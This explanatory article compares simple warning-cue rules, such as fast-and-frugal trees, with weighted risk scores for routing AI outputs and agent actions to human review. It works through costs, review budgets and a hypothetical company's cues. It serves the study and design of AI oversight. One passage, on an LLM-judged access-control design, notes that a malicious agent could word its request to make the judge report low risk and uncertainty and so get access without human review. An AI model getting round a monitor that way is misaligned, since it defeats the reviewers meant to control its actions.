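# Escalating AI outputs to human review: simple warning-cue rules compared with weighted risk scores

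## Routing AI outputs to human review

Escalation means sending an AI system's output to a human reviewer instead of releasing it automatically. Organisations escalate because some outputs are harmful or wrong, and their systems produce far more than staff can read. They therefore need a rule to select which outputs a person reads, and the rest are released unread. The rule uses cues, which are observable features of an output that help predict whether it is harmful or wrong, such as a missing source or a flag from a second model.

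The kind of output that reviewers check varies by workplace. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that answer questions over documents and tables, where reviewers check only the top of a ranked queue. In content moderation, a language model labels posts as, say, hateful or violent, and someone must decide whether to trust the label or call in a person. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this choice recurs billions of times a day. AI agents take actions such as running commands, editing files and deploying code, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) examines the approval gate that pauses a risky action until a person approves or rejects it.

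### Two kinds of rule

A pharmacy might have a chatbot that answers customers' questions and one pharmacist free to check answers before they go out. The pharmacy could send every answer that states a dose to the pharmacist, even if the answer quotes the official leaflet and the chatbot reports high confidence. This rule is non-compensatory, which means that a stronger cue decides the outcome and no combination of weaker cues can reverse it. Such rules can use more than one cue. For example, a fast-and-frugal tree checks cues one at a time and can reach a decision at every step.

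The pharmacy could also give each answer three points for stating a dose, two for lacking a source, two for low confidence and minus two for quoting the leaflet, and send any answer with four or more points to the pharmacist. An answer that states a dose and quotes the leaflet now scores one and goes straight to the customer. An answer with no dose, no source and low confidence scores four, so the pharmacist reads it. This rule is compensatory because cues can offset each other, and several weak ones can outweigh a strong one. The total is a weighted score, which is a sum of cue values, each multiplied by a weight. The pharmacy can compare this score with a threshold or use it to rank answers.

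Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, objects that weighted scores can let good performance on some measures hide a serious failure on another. Suppose a score for invoice-reading software gives 20% of its weight to getting the amounts right. A program that is always wrong about amounts but perfect at everything else scores 0.8, beating a program that scores 0.7 on every measure. Lonkar is judging whole systems rather than single outputs, and he does not conclude that composite scores are useless. The same arithmetic applies to single outputs, where weaker cues can outweigh an alarming one. It is less clear whether this is a flaw, since an alarming cue sometimes has an innocent explanation that the weaker cues may reveal.

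Simple rules and weighted scores both have supporters. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, lets automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and keeps human review for others, including those that are irreversible or high-impact. For moderation, Bachar and colleagues trained a weighted score on signals such as how evenly the language model spreads its probability over the possible labels and its stated confidence. Labels that score below a cutoff go to a person.

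### A worked example and the basic measures

This comparison uses a hypothetical company whose AI agents carry out 10,000 actions a day, 200 of them harmful. Its reviewers can read 500 a day. An action shows cue A if it is irreversible, cue B if a second model flags it, and cue C if it involves personal data.

| Cue | Share of harmful actions | Share of harmless actions | Harmful actions per day | Harmless actions per day |
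|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: irreversible | 60% | 1% | 120 | 98 |
| B: second model objects | 50% | 8% | 100 | 784 |
| C: personal data | 40% | 10% | 80 | 980 |

The cues are independent within each class. Among harmful actions, irreversible ones are no more or less likely than others to draw an objection from the second model, and the same is true among harmless actions. Real cues are rarely independent in this way, but the assumption simplifies the arithmetic.

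Two figures describe the company's situation before it chooses a rule. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are harmful or wrong, here 200 in 10,000, or 2%. The review budget is the number or share of outputs that reviewers can read in a given period, here 500 a day, or 5%.

If the company escalates on cue A alone, 218 actions go to review, the 120 harmful and 98 harmless ones that are irreversible. The hit rate, also known as sensitivity or recall, is the share of harmful outputs that the rule escalates, here 120 of 200, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that it escalates, here 98 of 9,800, or 1%. Precision is the share of escalated outputs that are harmful, here 120 of 218, or about 55%. The rule misses 80 harmful actions and leaves 282 of the day's 500 reads unused.

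Cue B alone would do much worse. It flags 884 actions, more than the reviewers can read, and a random 500 of those would include about 57 harmful ones.

Precision is the most easily misleading measure because it changes with the base rate even when the rule and the cues stay the same. If only 10 of the 10,000 actions were harmful, cue A would catch 6 of them along with about 100 harmless ones, and precision would fall below 6%. If half of all actions were harmful, precision would be 98%. Published tests often contain far more bad outputs than a working system would produce. Half of the 720 answers in the benchmark of Park and colleagues are wrong, and 83 of the 125 agent actions in Turan's set, which he weighted towards hard cases, require approval or blocking. Precision measured on either set would overstate the rule's precision at a base rate of 2%.

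The review budget can cap the hit rate. Park and colleagues report the share of wrong answers that nobody reviews, which is one minus the hit rate. With a budget of 20%, their reviewers read 144 answers, but 360 are wrong, so even a perfect ranking would leave 60% of the wrong answers unread. Their ranking by estimated risk left 60.5% unread, which is almost as good as the budget allows. The budget does not cap the hit rate at the invented company, where 500 reads would cover all 200 harmful actions if a rule could find them.

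Escalating more outputs also tends to raise both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, so a rule that catches more harm sends reviewers more harmless material. The severity of this tradeoff depends on the cues. It was about as bad as possible on Turan's hard cases, where his risk scorer caught every dangerous action only at a false-alarm rate of roughly 100%.

All these measures require someone to judge which outputs were harmful. Turan had a language model label 125 actions in the role of three reviewers, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. The exact figures shouldn't be relied on much because the reviewers were simulated, but a gap of that size could easily change which of two rules looks better. The example of the invented company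 avoids this problem by stipulating which outputs are harmful.

### When a review pays for itself

How suspicious should an output look before it deserves a reviewer's time? Let p be the probability that the output is harmful, c the cost of a review, L the loss if a harmful output gets out, and r the chance that the reviewer catches the harm when it is there. Releasing the output unread costs pL on average. Reviewing it costs c, plus the loss from harm that the reviewer overlooks, which averages p(1 − r)L. Review is the cheaper choice when

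c + p(1 − r)L < pL

Subtracting p(1 − r)L from both sides leaves c < prL, and so the rule is to escalate when

p > c/(rL)

Suppose a review costs 5, a harmful output causes a loss of 500, and the reviewer catches four harms in five. Then rL is 400 and the threshold is 5/400, or 0.0125, so an output is worth reviewing once it has more than a one in 80 chance of being harmful. At exactly that probability, the expected cost is 6.25 with or without review. Reviewers may find this low threshold discouraging, because 79 in 80 of the outputs that only just qualify will be harmless, even though the rule was right to send them.

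Several fields have arrived at this threshold. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) applies it to possibly faulty AI answers under the name of the cost-loss model, and assumes that the reviewer never errs, so the threshold is c/L. An answer with a 30% chance of being faulty then goes to review if a review costs 20% of the loss, but not if it costs 40%. In machine learning, the threshold follows from the principle of choosing the prediction with the lowest expected cost, as set out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001). Medicine has had a version since *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980). In the form given in *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), with harms and benefits valued equally, a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds the harm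 of the treatment divided by the product of the treatment's efficacy, which corresponds to r, and the harm of the disease.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) deliberately assumes that reviewers are always correct, to make the effects of the threshold and the budget easier to see. This amounts to setting r to 1, which in the example above would lower the threshold from 0.0125 to 0.01. A reviewer who caught only two in five harms would raise it to 0.025. Worse reviewers are a reason to escalate less, because each review prevents less harm. The value of r may also fall as the queue grows, because reviewers tire.

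The ratio of c to L matters more, and it varies widely. Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost of a review from moderators' hourly pay and the cost of an undetected error from the business it was likely to lose. By their estimate, a review costs about 64% as much as an undetected error. At that ratio, even with a faultless reviewer, the formula sends a label to review only if it is more likely wrong than right. Turan weighted letting through an action that should have been blocked 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, and under that weighting the best policy for his scorer was to escalate almost everything. He notes that he chose the 50 himself and that a lower ratio would have changed the result.

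The formula also assumes that a reviewer never spoils a good output. Lonkar drops that assumption and gives every reviewed item a fixed chance of still being wrong afterwards. Review is then worthwhile only when p exceeds c/L plus that chance. If c/L is 0.01 and one reviewed item in a hundred is still wrong, the threshold doubles to 0.02. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) separates the reviewer's mistakes into missed harms and false alarms. When harm is rare, nearly all reviewed outputs are harmless, so even a small tendency to block good ones can cancel out the expected savings from review. Wrongly blocking an agent's action may only delay it, but a moderator who takes down a legitimate post does more damage.

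The threshold doesn't account for reviewers' limited time. Without cues, each of the invented company's 10,000 actions has a 2% chance of being harmful. At the costs above, the threshold is 1.25%, so every action is worth reviewing, but the reviewers can read only 500. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* proves that, with room for k reviews, the best policy is to send the k cases with the largest expected saving, stopping early if no remaining case has a positive expected saving. In the simple model, the expected saving from one review is prL − c. If review costs and losses are the same for every action, and the reviewers are equally good at all of them, the order depends only on p, so the company needs to rank its actions by their probability of harm. The proof assumes that the probabilities are accurate, which is a demanding requirement for most scoring systems.

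Cue A lets the company begin ranking actions by risk. An irreversible action has a 55% chance of being harmful, far above the bar. Reading all 218 irreversible actions costs 1,090. Reviewers who catch four harms in five would stop 96 of the 120 harmful ones and avoid losses of 48,000. (A rule "catches" an action when it puts the action in front of a reviewer, so cue A catches all 120, including the 24 that reviewers miss.) The other 9,782 actions contain 80 harmful ones, a rate of 0.8%, which is below the bar. If the company used its 282 spare reads on these actions at random, it would pay 1,410 to avoid losses of about 920, so with cue A alone it should leave those reads unused. Cues B and C could change that by identifying which of the remaining actions are worth reviewing, and the two kinds of rule differ in how they use these weaker cues.

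### Where the dispute comes from

The debate over simple rules and weighted scores predates AI systems. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, and found that the formulas did better. His 1996 preface, excerpted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, cites a later analysis of 136 studies in which no more than 5% favoured the clinicians. Weighted sums owe much of their reputation to these results, although the comparison was with unaided human judgment rather than simple rules. The case for simple rules grew out of research on bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's term for choosing well with the information and computing power available. Following Simon, *Reasoning the fast and frugal way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) proposed a family of methods that decide on a single reason.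 It tested one of these, take-the-best, in a simulation against procedures that aim to use all the information. Take-the-best uses the most trustworthy cue that distinguishes the options and ignores the rest, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry classes it as non-compensatory.

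## The case for escalating on one strong cue

Gigerenzer and Goldstein designed take-the-best for choosing between two options, for example to judge which of two German cities has more inhabitants. It ranks cues by how often each one points to the larger city when the two cities differ on it. The cues include whether a city is a state capital and whether it has a team in the national football league. Take-the-best then checks the cues in order and picks the city favoured by the first one on which the cities differ.

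An AI output usually arrives alone, and the choice is between review and release. Fast-and-frugal trees, which Laura Martignon and colleagues introduced in 2003, apply the same idea to choices of that kind. For the company whose agents carry out 10,000 actions a day, one such tree runs as follows:

1. If the action is irreversible (cue A), escalate it.
2. Otherwise, if the second model doesn't object (cue B is absent), release it.
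3. Otherwise, escalate the action if it involves personal data (cue C) and release it if not.

Step 1 sends 218 actions to review, 120 of them harmful. Step 2 releases 8,966 of the other 9,782, including 40 harmful ones. Of the remaining 816, step 3 escalates the 94 that involve personal data, 16 of them harmful. In all, about 312 actions go to review, and the tree catches 136 of the 200 harmful ones. The hit rate is 68%, the false-alarm rate is 1.8% and precision is 44%. Compared with escalating on cue A alone, the tree catches 16 more harmful actions and requires reviewers to read 94 more actions.

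The tree is non-compensatory in both directions. Whatever the other cues are, it sends every irreversible action to the reviewers and never sends a reversible action that the second model has let pass.

### Why ignoring cues might not hurt

A rule that ignores some cues is not necessarily less accurate than one that uses them all. Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer (2011), in *A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees*, explain why using the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between "small" and "large" worlds. In a small world, such as a lottery, the decision maker knows every possible outcome and its probability, and no rule can beat one that combines all the information correctly. Most real decisions belong to a large world, where people have to estimate the probabilities from limited experience and conditions may change.

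Complex rules become less reliable when their weights have to be estimated from past cases, because those cases contain coincidences as well as real patterns. If five of the last six harmful actions happened on a Tuesday, a formula that includes the day of the week will give Tuesday a high weight. Statisticians call this overfitting, which means that the rule does well on the cases used to fit it and worse on new ones. A three-cue tree has little to estimate, so it is less likely to be fitted to coincidences.

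Bornmann and Marewski (2019), in *Heuristics as conceptual lens for understanding and studying the usage of bibliometrics*, summarise the research programme that grew up around Gigerenzer. In their account, a simple rule can save effort without losing accuracy, because ignoring misleading information can improve a decision. They add that few, if any, such rules are good or bad in themselves, because performance depends on the environment. A simple rule can match a complex one in the right conditions, and comparisons on many datasets have often found that the two perform similarly.

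The practical advantages depend less on the environment. Paramedics sort casualties with a decision tree called START, which has up to five checks, but they can decide that a casualty who can walk can wait without taking a pulse. In the same way, an irreversible action goes to a reviewer even if the second model has crashed, whereas a weighted score would need a substitute for that model's missing input. The company can also give its staff the whole rule in one sentence: escalate every irreversible action, and any other action that the second model flags and that involves personal data. If a harmful action gets through, anyone can find the step that released it.

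### Building a tree from labelled cases

Phillips, Neth and colleagues (2017), in *FFTrees*, divide building a fast-and-frugal tree into four choices. The builder selects the cues, sets a threshold that turns each cue into a yes or a no, orders the cues, and decides which answer leads to an exit at each step. Irreversibility is already a yes or a no, but a model's stated confidence needs a threshold. Phillips and colleagues also wrote FFTrees, a free package for the statistical language R that makes these choices from data.

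Two older methods, max and zig-zag, need only pencil and paper. Both split numerical cues at the median, then calculate for each cue how often a case is bad when the cue is present and how often it is fine when the cue is absent. Max ranks the cues by the higher of these two figures, which also determines whether a cue's exit escalates or releases the case. Zig-zag alternates between escalate and release exits, each time taking the unused cue with the highest figure for that exit.

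Max performs badly when harm is rare. For each cue, about 99% of the company's actions without it are harmless, because almost all actions are harmless. Only 55% of the actions with cue A, the best warning available, are harmful. Max would therefore give every cue a release exit. The resulting tree escalates only actions that show all three cues, and it catches 24 of the 200 harmful actions. Zig-zag avoids this problem if it starts with an escalate exit, in which case it produces the tree above.

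Phillips and colleagues added a method called ifan. It tries up to 20 cutoffs for each numerical cue and keeps the one with the best balanced accuracy, which is the average of the hit rate and the share of acceptable cases that the cue lets through. It ranks the cues by the same measure, keeps at most four, and builds a tree for every possible arrangement of exits. After trimming steps that decide fewer than 10% of the cases, it picks the tree with the highest weighted accuracy:

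w × hit rate + (1 − w) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

The user sets w according to how much misses matter compared with false alarms. A variant, dfan, recalculates the cutoffs and the ranking at each step, using only the cases not yet classified. It can find a cue that is weak overall but strong among those cases, but it is more likely to overfit.

These defaults don't suit every review queue. With w at 0.5, ifan would trim the company's check for personal data because only 8% of actions reach it. It would escalate every action that shows cue A or cue B, which comes to 1,034 actions a day, twice what the reviewers can read. Weighted accuracy doesn't account for a review budget. Turning off the trimming and setting w to 0.3 would restore the original tree.

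The documentation for FFTrees includes a test on heart disease data, using 150 patients to build the tree and 153 others to check it. The tree classified 82% of the new patients correctly, compared with 80% for logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a weighted score, and 86% for a random forest, which combines many larger trees. It found 64 of the 73 patients with heart disease, nine more than regression did, but raised 19 false alarms, compared with 13 for regression. This is limited evidence from one small dataset, but it illustrates supporters' claim that trees are competitive.

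A tree and a regression can still give different results for individual cases. Phillips and colleagues describe a 65-year-old woman with atypical chest pain and a normal scan of blood flow to the heart. Their tree classifies her as low risk at the second step, so it never reaches the third cue, an X-ray finding that would have pointed to high risk. Their regression gives her a 71% chance of heart disease. Phillips and colleagues don't say which result was right, but the example shows how a release exit can prevent a later warning cue from being checked.

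### How the exits set the threshold

At every step except the last, the builder can attach the exit to either answer: escalate if the cue is present, or release if it is absent. The last step has an exit on both sides. A tree with m cues in a fixed order therefore involves m − 1 two-way choices, which gives 2^(m−1) exit patterns. Three cues allow four patterns and five cues allow 16. With the order A, B, C, the company could choose among these:

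| Exit at A | Exit at B | Actions escalated | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate if present | Escalate if present | Any with at least one cue | 176 (88%) | 1,767 (18%) | 1,943 |
| Escalate if present | Release if absent | Those with A, or with both B and C | 136 (68%) | 176 (1.8%) | 312 |
| Release if absent | Escalate if present | Those with A and either B or C | 84 (42%) | 17 (0.2%) | 101 |
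| Release if absent | Release if absent | Those with all three cues | 24 (12%) | 1 (0.01%) | 25 |

Hits and false alarms fall together from the top row to the bottom. Luan and colleagues proved that this always happens when trees use the same cues in the same order. If two such trees are compared at the first step where their exits differ, the tree with the escalate exit there has hit and false-alarm rates at least as high as the other's. It escalates every case that reaches the step and shows the cue. The other tree releases every case that reaches the step without the cue, so from that step on it can escalate only cases that the first tree also escalates.

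Later exits can't reverse the effect of the first. With five cues, a tree that can escalate at the first cue but not at the next three escalates at least as many outputs as a tree that can release at the first cue and escalate at each of the next three. The proof holds for any distribution of the cues.

The eight possible cue profiles can be listed from 111 down to 000, with 1 for a cue that is present and 0 for one that is absent. Martignon, Erickson and Viale (2022), in *Transparent, simple and robust fast-and-frugal trees and their construction*, recall a theorem that each tree cuts this list at one point and escalates everything above the cut. The four trees in the table escalate the top seven, five, three and one profiles. The exit pattern therefore sets the cut, as a threshold does for a score, and a score with suitable weights can make the same cut.

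Signal-detection theory, the framework that Luan and colleagues used, separates this threshold from sensitivity, which is how well a rule tells bad cases from good ones. It measures sensitivity as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Cue A has a d′ of about 2.6, cue B 1.4 and cue C 1.0. The four trees all fall between 2.1 and 2.7, although their hit rates run from 12% to 88%. Luan and colleagues found the same pattern in 6,006 simulated conditions with three cues. Changing the exits mostly changed how readily a tree raised the alarm and had little effect on how well it discriminated.

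The builder can choose a pattern with only a rough idea of which error costs more. With the same costs and reviewer accuracy as before, the tree that escalates on any cue would save the company about 60,700 a day, against 52,800 for the tree that sends 312 actions. But the reviewers can't read the 1,943 actions that the any-cue tree would send them. A random 500 of those would include only about 45 harmful ones, so the tree that sends 312 is the better choice.

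The exits give only coarse control over how many actions are escalated, though. The budget of 500 falls in the gap between 312 and 1,943, and no reordering of the cues gives a tree that escalates between 312 and 917 actions. The company is left with 188 unused reads, while its tree releases about 720 actions that the second model flagged but that involve no personal data. These actions have a 3.3% chance of harm, well above the 1.25% needed to justify a review. More cues would allow finer steps, which Luan and colleagues found to be the main benefit of adding weak cues to a tree, because they did little to improve its sensitivity.

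Luan and colleagues showed that, with three cues, sensitivity depends at most on which cue comes first, not on the order of the other two. The company can therefore save money by checking for personal data before it consults the second model. The same 312 actions go to review, but the second model examines only 1,002 actions instead of 9,782.

Luan and colleagues also compared trees with an ideal rule that combines all the cues and accounts for the correlations between them. Given exact knowledge of the cues, the ideal rule had an average d′ of 2.37, clearly better than the trees' 1.94. It always used three cues, while the trees used 1.75 on average. When both were estimated from a sample, the ideal rule didn't outperform the trees until the sample reached 200 cases.

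That threshold would be much higher for most review queues. Half of the simulated cases were bad, so a sample of 200 contained about 100 bad cases. At a base rate of 2%, the company would have to label about 5,000 randomly chosen actions to find as many. The simulation also included a simple majority vote among the cues, a compensatory rule. Its average d′ was 1.92, and small samples did not reduce its accuracy. The vote needed more cues than the trees, and its fixed threshold hurt it when one kind of error was more serious than the other. The accuracy results therefore support simple rules in general more than they support relying on one strong cue.

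### The coronary-care tree

The best-known fast-and-frugal tree sorts patients with chest pain. Doctors have to decide who goes to the coronary care unit and who gets an ordinary bed, because the unit, like a team of reviewers, has limited capacity. Hagen (1997), in *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units*, noted that more than half of the patients admitted to US hospitals with chest pain did not have acute cardiac ischaemia, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart.

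In *What Alters Physicians' Decisions to Admit to the Coronary Care Unit?*, Green and Mehr (1997) set out to study the Heart Disease Predictive Instrument, not a decision tree. The instrument is a logistic formula that turns seven findings into a probability. In alternate weeks for a year, the junior doctors at a 100-bed rural hospital had a card with these probabilities. The card made little difference to admissions. Doctors sent 17 of 30 patients (57%) to the unit in weeks with the card and 31 of 59 (53%) in weeks without it.

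Surprisingly, the doctors had already changed their practice before the trial. They had sent 90% of such patients to the unit in 1984 and 1985, but 56% in the six months before the trial. The only obvious cause was a conference at which Green had presented the instrument. Without calculating anything, the doctors were now as accurate as the formula at its best.

Green and Mehr suspected that the doctors had simply learned which findings mattered. To show that this was possible, they tested two rules that a doctor could apply mentally. The first, a decision tree they called "take the best", sends a patient to the unit if the electrocardiogram shows a change in the ST segment, a part of the heart's electrical trace. It also sends a patient whose chief complaint is chest pain and who has at least one other finding on the list. The second, a tally, sends any patient with more than two of the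 findings. Both rules did as well as the formula and the doctors.

Like the company's tree, this one requires either one strong cue or two weaker ones together. Martignon, Erickson and Viale rebuilt it step by step from the records of the trial year's 89 patients, 15 of whom had heart attacks. The ST change alone picks out 33 patients, including 13 of the 15. The full tree picks out about 50 and includes all 15. They also checked whether the absence of chest pain should cancel an ST change. Ten patients had the change without the pain, and three of them had heart attacks, so cancelling would have been a mistake. This supports a non-compensatory rule, although ten patients are very few.

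Later papers describe the tree's performance more favorably than the original study did. Luan and colleagues credit it with higher overall accuracy than the regression formula, and Bornmann and Marewski write that it can lead to better outcomes. Green and Mehr wrote only that it performed "as well as" the formula. The tally, a compensatory rule, did equally well, so their data give no reason to prefer one strong cue to a count of several.

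The study has other limits. Green and Mehr devised the tree after the fact to illustrate an explanation, and they didn't test it on new patients. Their data came from one small hospital and included few heart attacks, and they acknowledged that they couldn't exclude other reasons for the doctors' improvement. Hagen questioned whether the intervention was just one talk, since the doctors also got informal feedback over several months.

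### A design for AI agents

Some proposed controls for AI agents also escalate on a single cue. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) describes one for agents that request access to a company's tools for tasks that no existing policy covers. A language model drafts the permissions the task needs, gives the task a risk score and estimates its own uncertainty. If either the risk or the uncertainty exceeds its limit, the request goes to a human security officer, so a high-risk request gets human review even when the model is confident.

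The risk score can also be non-compensatory. Fleming and colleagues allow for a weighted sum, but they describe a more cautious option that scores a task by its most dangerous tool. In their example, an agent wants to isolate a compromised database and restore it from a backup. The firewall change has a risk of 9.5 out of 10 and the restoration 7.0, so the task scores 9.5, above the limit of 8. The average would be 8.25, and adding a low-risk tool rated 2.0 would lower the average to about 6.2, under the limit. The maximum would stay at 9.5 however many low-risk tools the agent added. An agent that reads sales leads and posts a count to a chat channel scores 3.0, with an uncertainty of 0.10, and gets its access automatically.

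Fleming and colleagues illustrate the design with these examples but report no test of it. A rule that escalates when any limit is exceeded has the most lenient exit pattern, so adding a limit can increase hits and false alarms but never reduce them. The number of requests that reach the security officer therefore depends heavily on where the company sets the limits. Fleming and colleagues recognize the risk of alert fatigue and want the officer's screen to show the reason for each escalation, for example that the task touches the firewall. This kind of rule makes that easy because the reason is simply the limit that was exceeded.

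The design relies on the judge to produce both the risk and uncertainty scores. Fleming and colleagues leave for future work how to make the judge's stated uncertainty match how often it is wrong, and how to stop a malicious agent from manipulating the scores through the wording of its request. An agent that persuaded the judge to report low scores for both would get access without human review.

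## The case for adding up weighted evidence

The company's tree treats all the actions it releases alike, although an action that only the second model flagged is about 11 times as likely to be harmful as one with no cues. Supporters of weighted scores would give every cue some weight, because several moderate cues together can be stronger evidence of harm than one striking cue.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes 27 people who counted how often they and their partners made love and how often they argued, and who rated their own happiness. Neither count alone was a statistically significant predictor of happiness, but lovemaking minus arguments had a correlation of 0.40 with it.

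Meehl had found that formulas predict better than clinicians. Dawes's explanation was that people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. He cites a 1972 study by Einhorn in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated how severe each case was overall. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did. This suggests that experts should choose the cues for a review queue and a formula should combine them.

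### Deriving the score

The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. Before anyone looks at the cues, the odds that one of the company's actions is harmful are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. By Bayes' rule, each cue multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the frequency of that cue value among harmful actions divided by its frequency among harmless ones. Irreversibility is present in 60% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones, so its presence multiplies the odds by 60. It is absent in 40% of harmful actions and 99% of harmless ones, so its absence multiplies the odds by about 0.40.

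Because the cues are independent within each class, the company can multiply by one ratio after another without counting any evidence twice. Natural logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

log-odds of harm = log(1/49) + log LR(A) + log LR(B) + log LR(C)

Each cue contributes one number when it is present and another when it is absent, and its weight is the gap between them. For cue A the numbers are 4.09 and −0.91, which gives a weight of 5.00. The same calculation gives 2.44 for cue B and 1.79 for cue C. With the constants collected, the score is

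log-odds of harm = −5.81 + 5.00A + 2.44B + 1.79C

where each letter stands for 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it is absent. An irreversible action that the second model has flagged scores 1.63. That corresponds to odds of about 5 to 1, or an 84% chance of harm. The eight possible profiles rank as follows:

| Cues present | Sum of weights | Chance of harm | Actions per day | Harmful | Actions so far | Harmful so far |
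|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 9.23 | 97% | 25 | 24 | 25 | 24 |
| A and B | 7.44 | 84% | 43 | 36 | 68 | 60 |
| A and C | 6.79 | 73% | 33 | 24 | 101 | 84 |
| A only | 5.00 | 31% | 117 | 36 | 218 | 120 |
| B and C | 4.23 | 17% | 94 | 16 | 312 | 136 |
| B only | 2.44 | 3.3% | 723 | 24 | 1,034 | 160 |
| C only | 1.79 | 1.8% | 909 | 16 | 1,943 | 176 |
| None | 0 | 0.3% | 8,057 | 24 | 10,000 | 200 |

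Reviewers work down the table. The first five groups contain the same 312 actions that the tree escalates, 136 of them harmful. Reviewers use the remaining 188 reviews on a random quarter of the actions that show only cue B, and find about six more harmful ones. With 500 reviews, they catch about 142 of the 200 harmful actions, a hit rate of 71%.

The score's only advantage over the tree here is the six extra catches, which are worth about 1,560 a day after the cost of the extra reads. Cues B and C together weigh 4.23, less than cue A alone.

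One more moderate cue would change that. Suppose the company adds a cue D, such as an agent working outside office hours, that is as informative as cue C and independent of the others. A reversible action with B, C and D would then have a 45% chance of being harmful, compared with 23% for an irreversible action with none of those three. A queue that put every irreversible action first would rank the action less likely to be harmful above the other.

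### What the Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees

No rule using the same three cues and 500 reads can catch more than 142 harmful actions, a hit rate of 71%, provided the company knows the true probabilities. This follows from a lemma the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933. They showed that among all rules that stay within a given false-alarm rate, the one that escalates the cases with the highest likelihood ratios has the highest hit rate. The company's 500 reads include about 358 harmless actions, so its false-alarm rate is 3.7%.

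Brown (2011), in *ECE531 Lecture 2b*, compares the problem to buying food for a hike with five dollars. To get the most calories, the hiker buys the foods with the most calories per dollar first and continues down the list until the money runs out, perhaps buying only part of the last item. Similarly, the company wants to catch as many harmful actions as it can for a given number of false alarms. Escalating the actions that show only cue A catches 36 harmful actions and raises 81 false alarms. Escalating actions that show only cue B would catch about three harmful actions for the same number of false alarms. *The Shadow Price of Power* (2009) puts this in economic terms, saying that a rule should keep adding cases until the benefit of the next one no longer exceeds its cost.

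The lemma applies to a cap on false alarms, while the company caps total reads, but ranking outputs by likelihood ratio is best in both cases because a higher ratio always means a higher probability of harm. The lemma doesn't determine how far down the ranking to read. *Significance, Power, and the Will to Believe* (2009) quotes a passage in which Neyman and Pearson ask whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or to acquit a guilty one. They left that balance to the investigator. A company can decide it based on its costs or its budget.

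The guarantee no longer holds once someone has to estimate the probabilities. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) notes that a learning system can't compute the optimal rule without the true distributions. A system can instead estimate both distributions and take their ratio, but *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) considers one such rule to have limited practical value unless the cues are few and the sample is large. Twenty yes-or-no cues produce over a million profiles, and most of them would never appear in the company's labelled data. A weighted sum needs only 20 weights and a constant, but it relies on an assumption about how the cues combine. If that assumption is wrong, the ranking may no longer be the best one.

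A larger sample doesn't remove the problem caused by wrong labels. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) corrects the estimates for mislabelled cases and proves that the corrected rule keeps one type of error within the user's limit. But the proof is asymptotic, meaning it describes what happens as the sample grows without bound.

Suppose the company labels 1,000 randomly chosen actions. About 20 will be harmful, and the estimated weight of cue A could easily fall between 3.9 and 6.1. Cue C also has roughly a one-in-six chance of looking stronger than cue B. If that happened, reviewers would use their 188 spare reads on actions that show only cue C, and would still catch 139 harmful actions, only three fewer than the 142 they would otherwise catch.

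### Dawes's improper models

Dawes based his argument on this tolerance for wrong weights. He called a linear model "proper" if its weights are fitted to predict the outcome as well as possible, and "improper" if they are chosen any other way, such as by intuition, at random or by making them all equal. For each of several prediction problems, he and Corrigan generated 10,000 sets of random weights, fixing only the signs so that every cue counted in the right direction. The table gives correlations between predictions and outcomes for three of the problems.

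| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights (average) | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (861 patients, 11 cues) | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades (90 students, 10 cues) | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings (111 students, 3 cues) | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Even random weights predicted better than the judges did. Equal weights predicted better than regression for both sets of students, and regression was clearly better only for the patients, where it had 78 cases per cue. Dawes's rule of thumb is that regression needs 15 to 20 cases per cue to predict new cases better than equal weights do. For the company, that would be far too few, because three cues would require at most 60 labelled actions, and at a base rate of 2% only about one of those would be harmful.

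Equal weights do well because weights near the best ones give almost the same predictions, which Dawes calls a "flat maximum". If two cues are uncorrelated, totals that double the weight of one still have a correlation of 0.80 with totals that double the weight of the other. The signs of the weights have to be right, though, and the result is less dependable when cues are negatively correlated. Equal weights also need no labels, and Dawes recommends them when nobody can measure the outcome.

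Critics objected that correlations ignore the fact that some errors are worse than others. Dawes replied that a graduate school has k places and N applicants, so it needs a good ranking. A review team that can read 500 outputs is in much the same position. But a correlation reflects how well a score ranks all the cases, and the team will read only the top few per cent.

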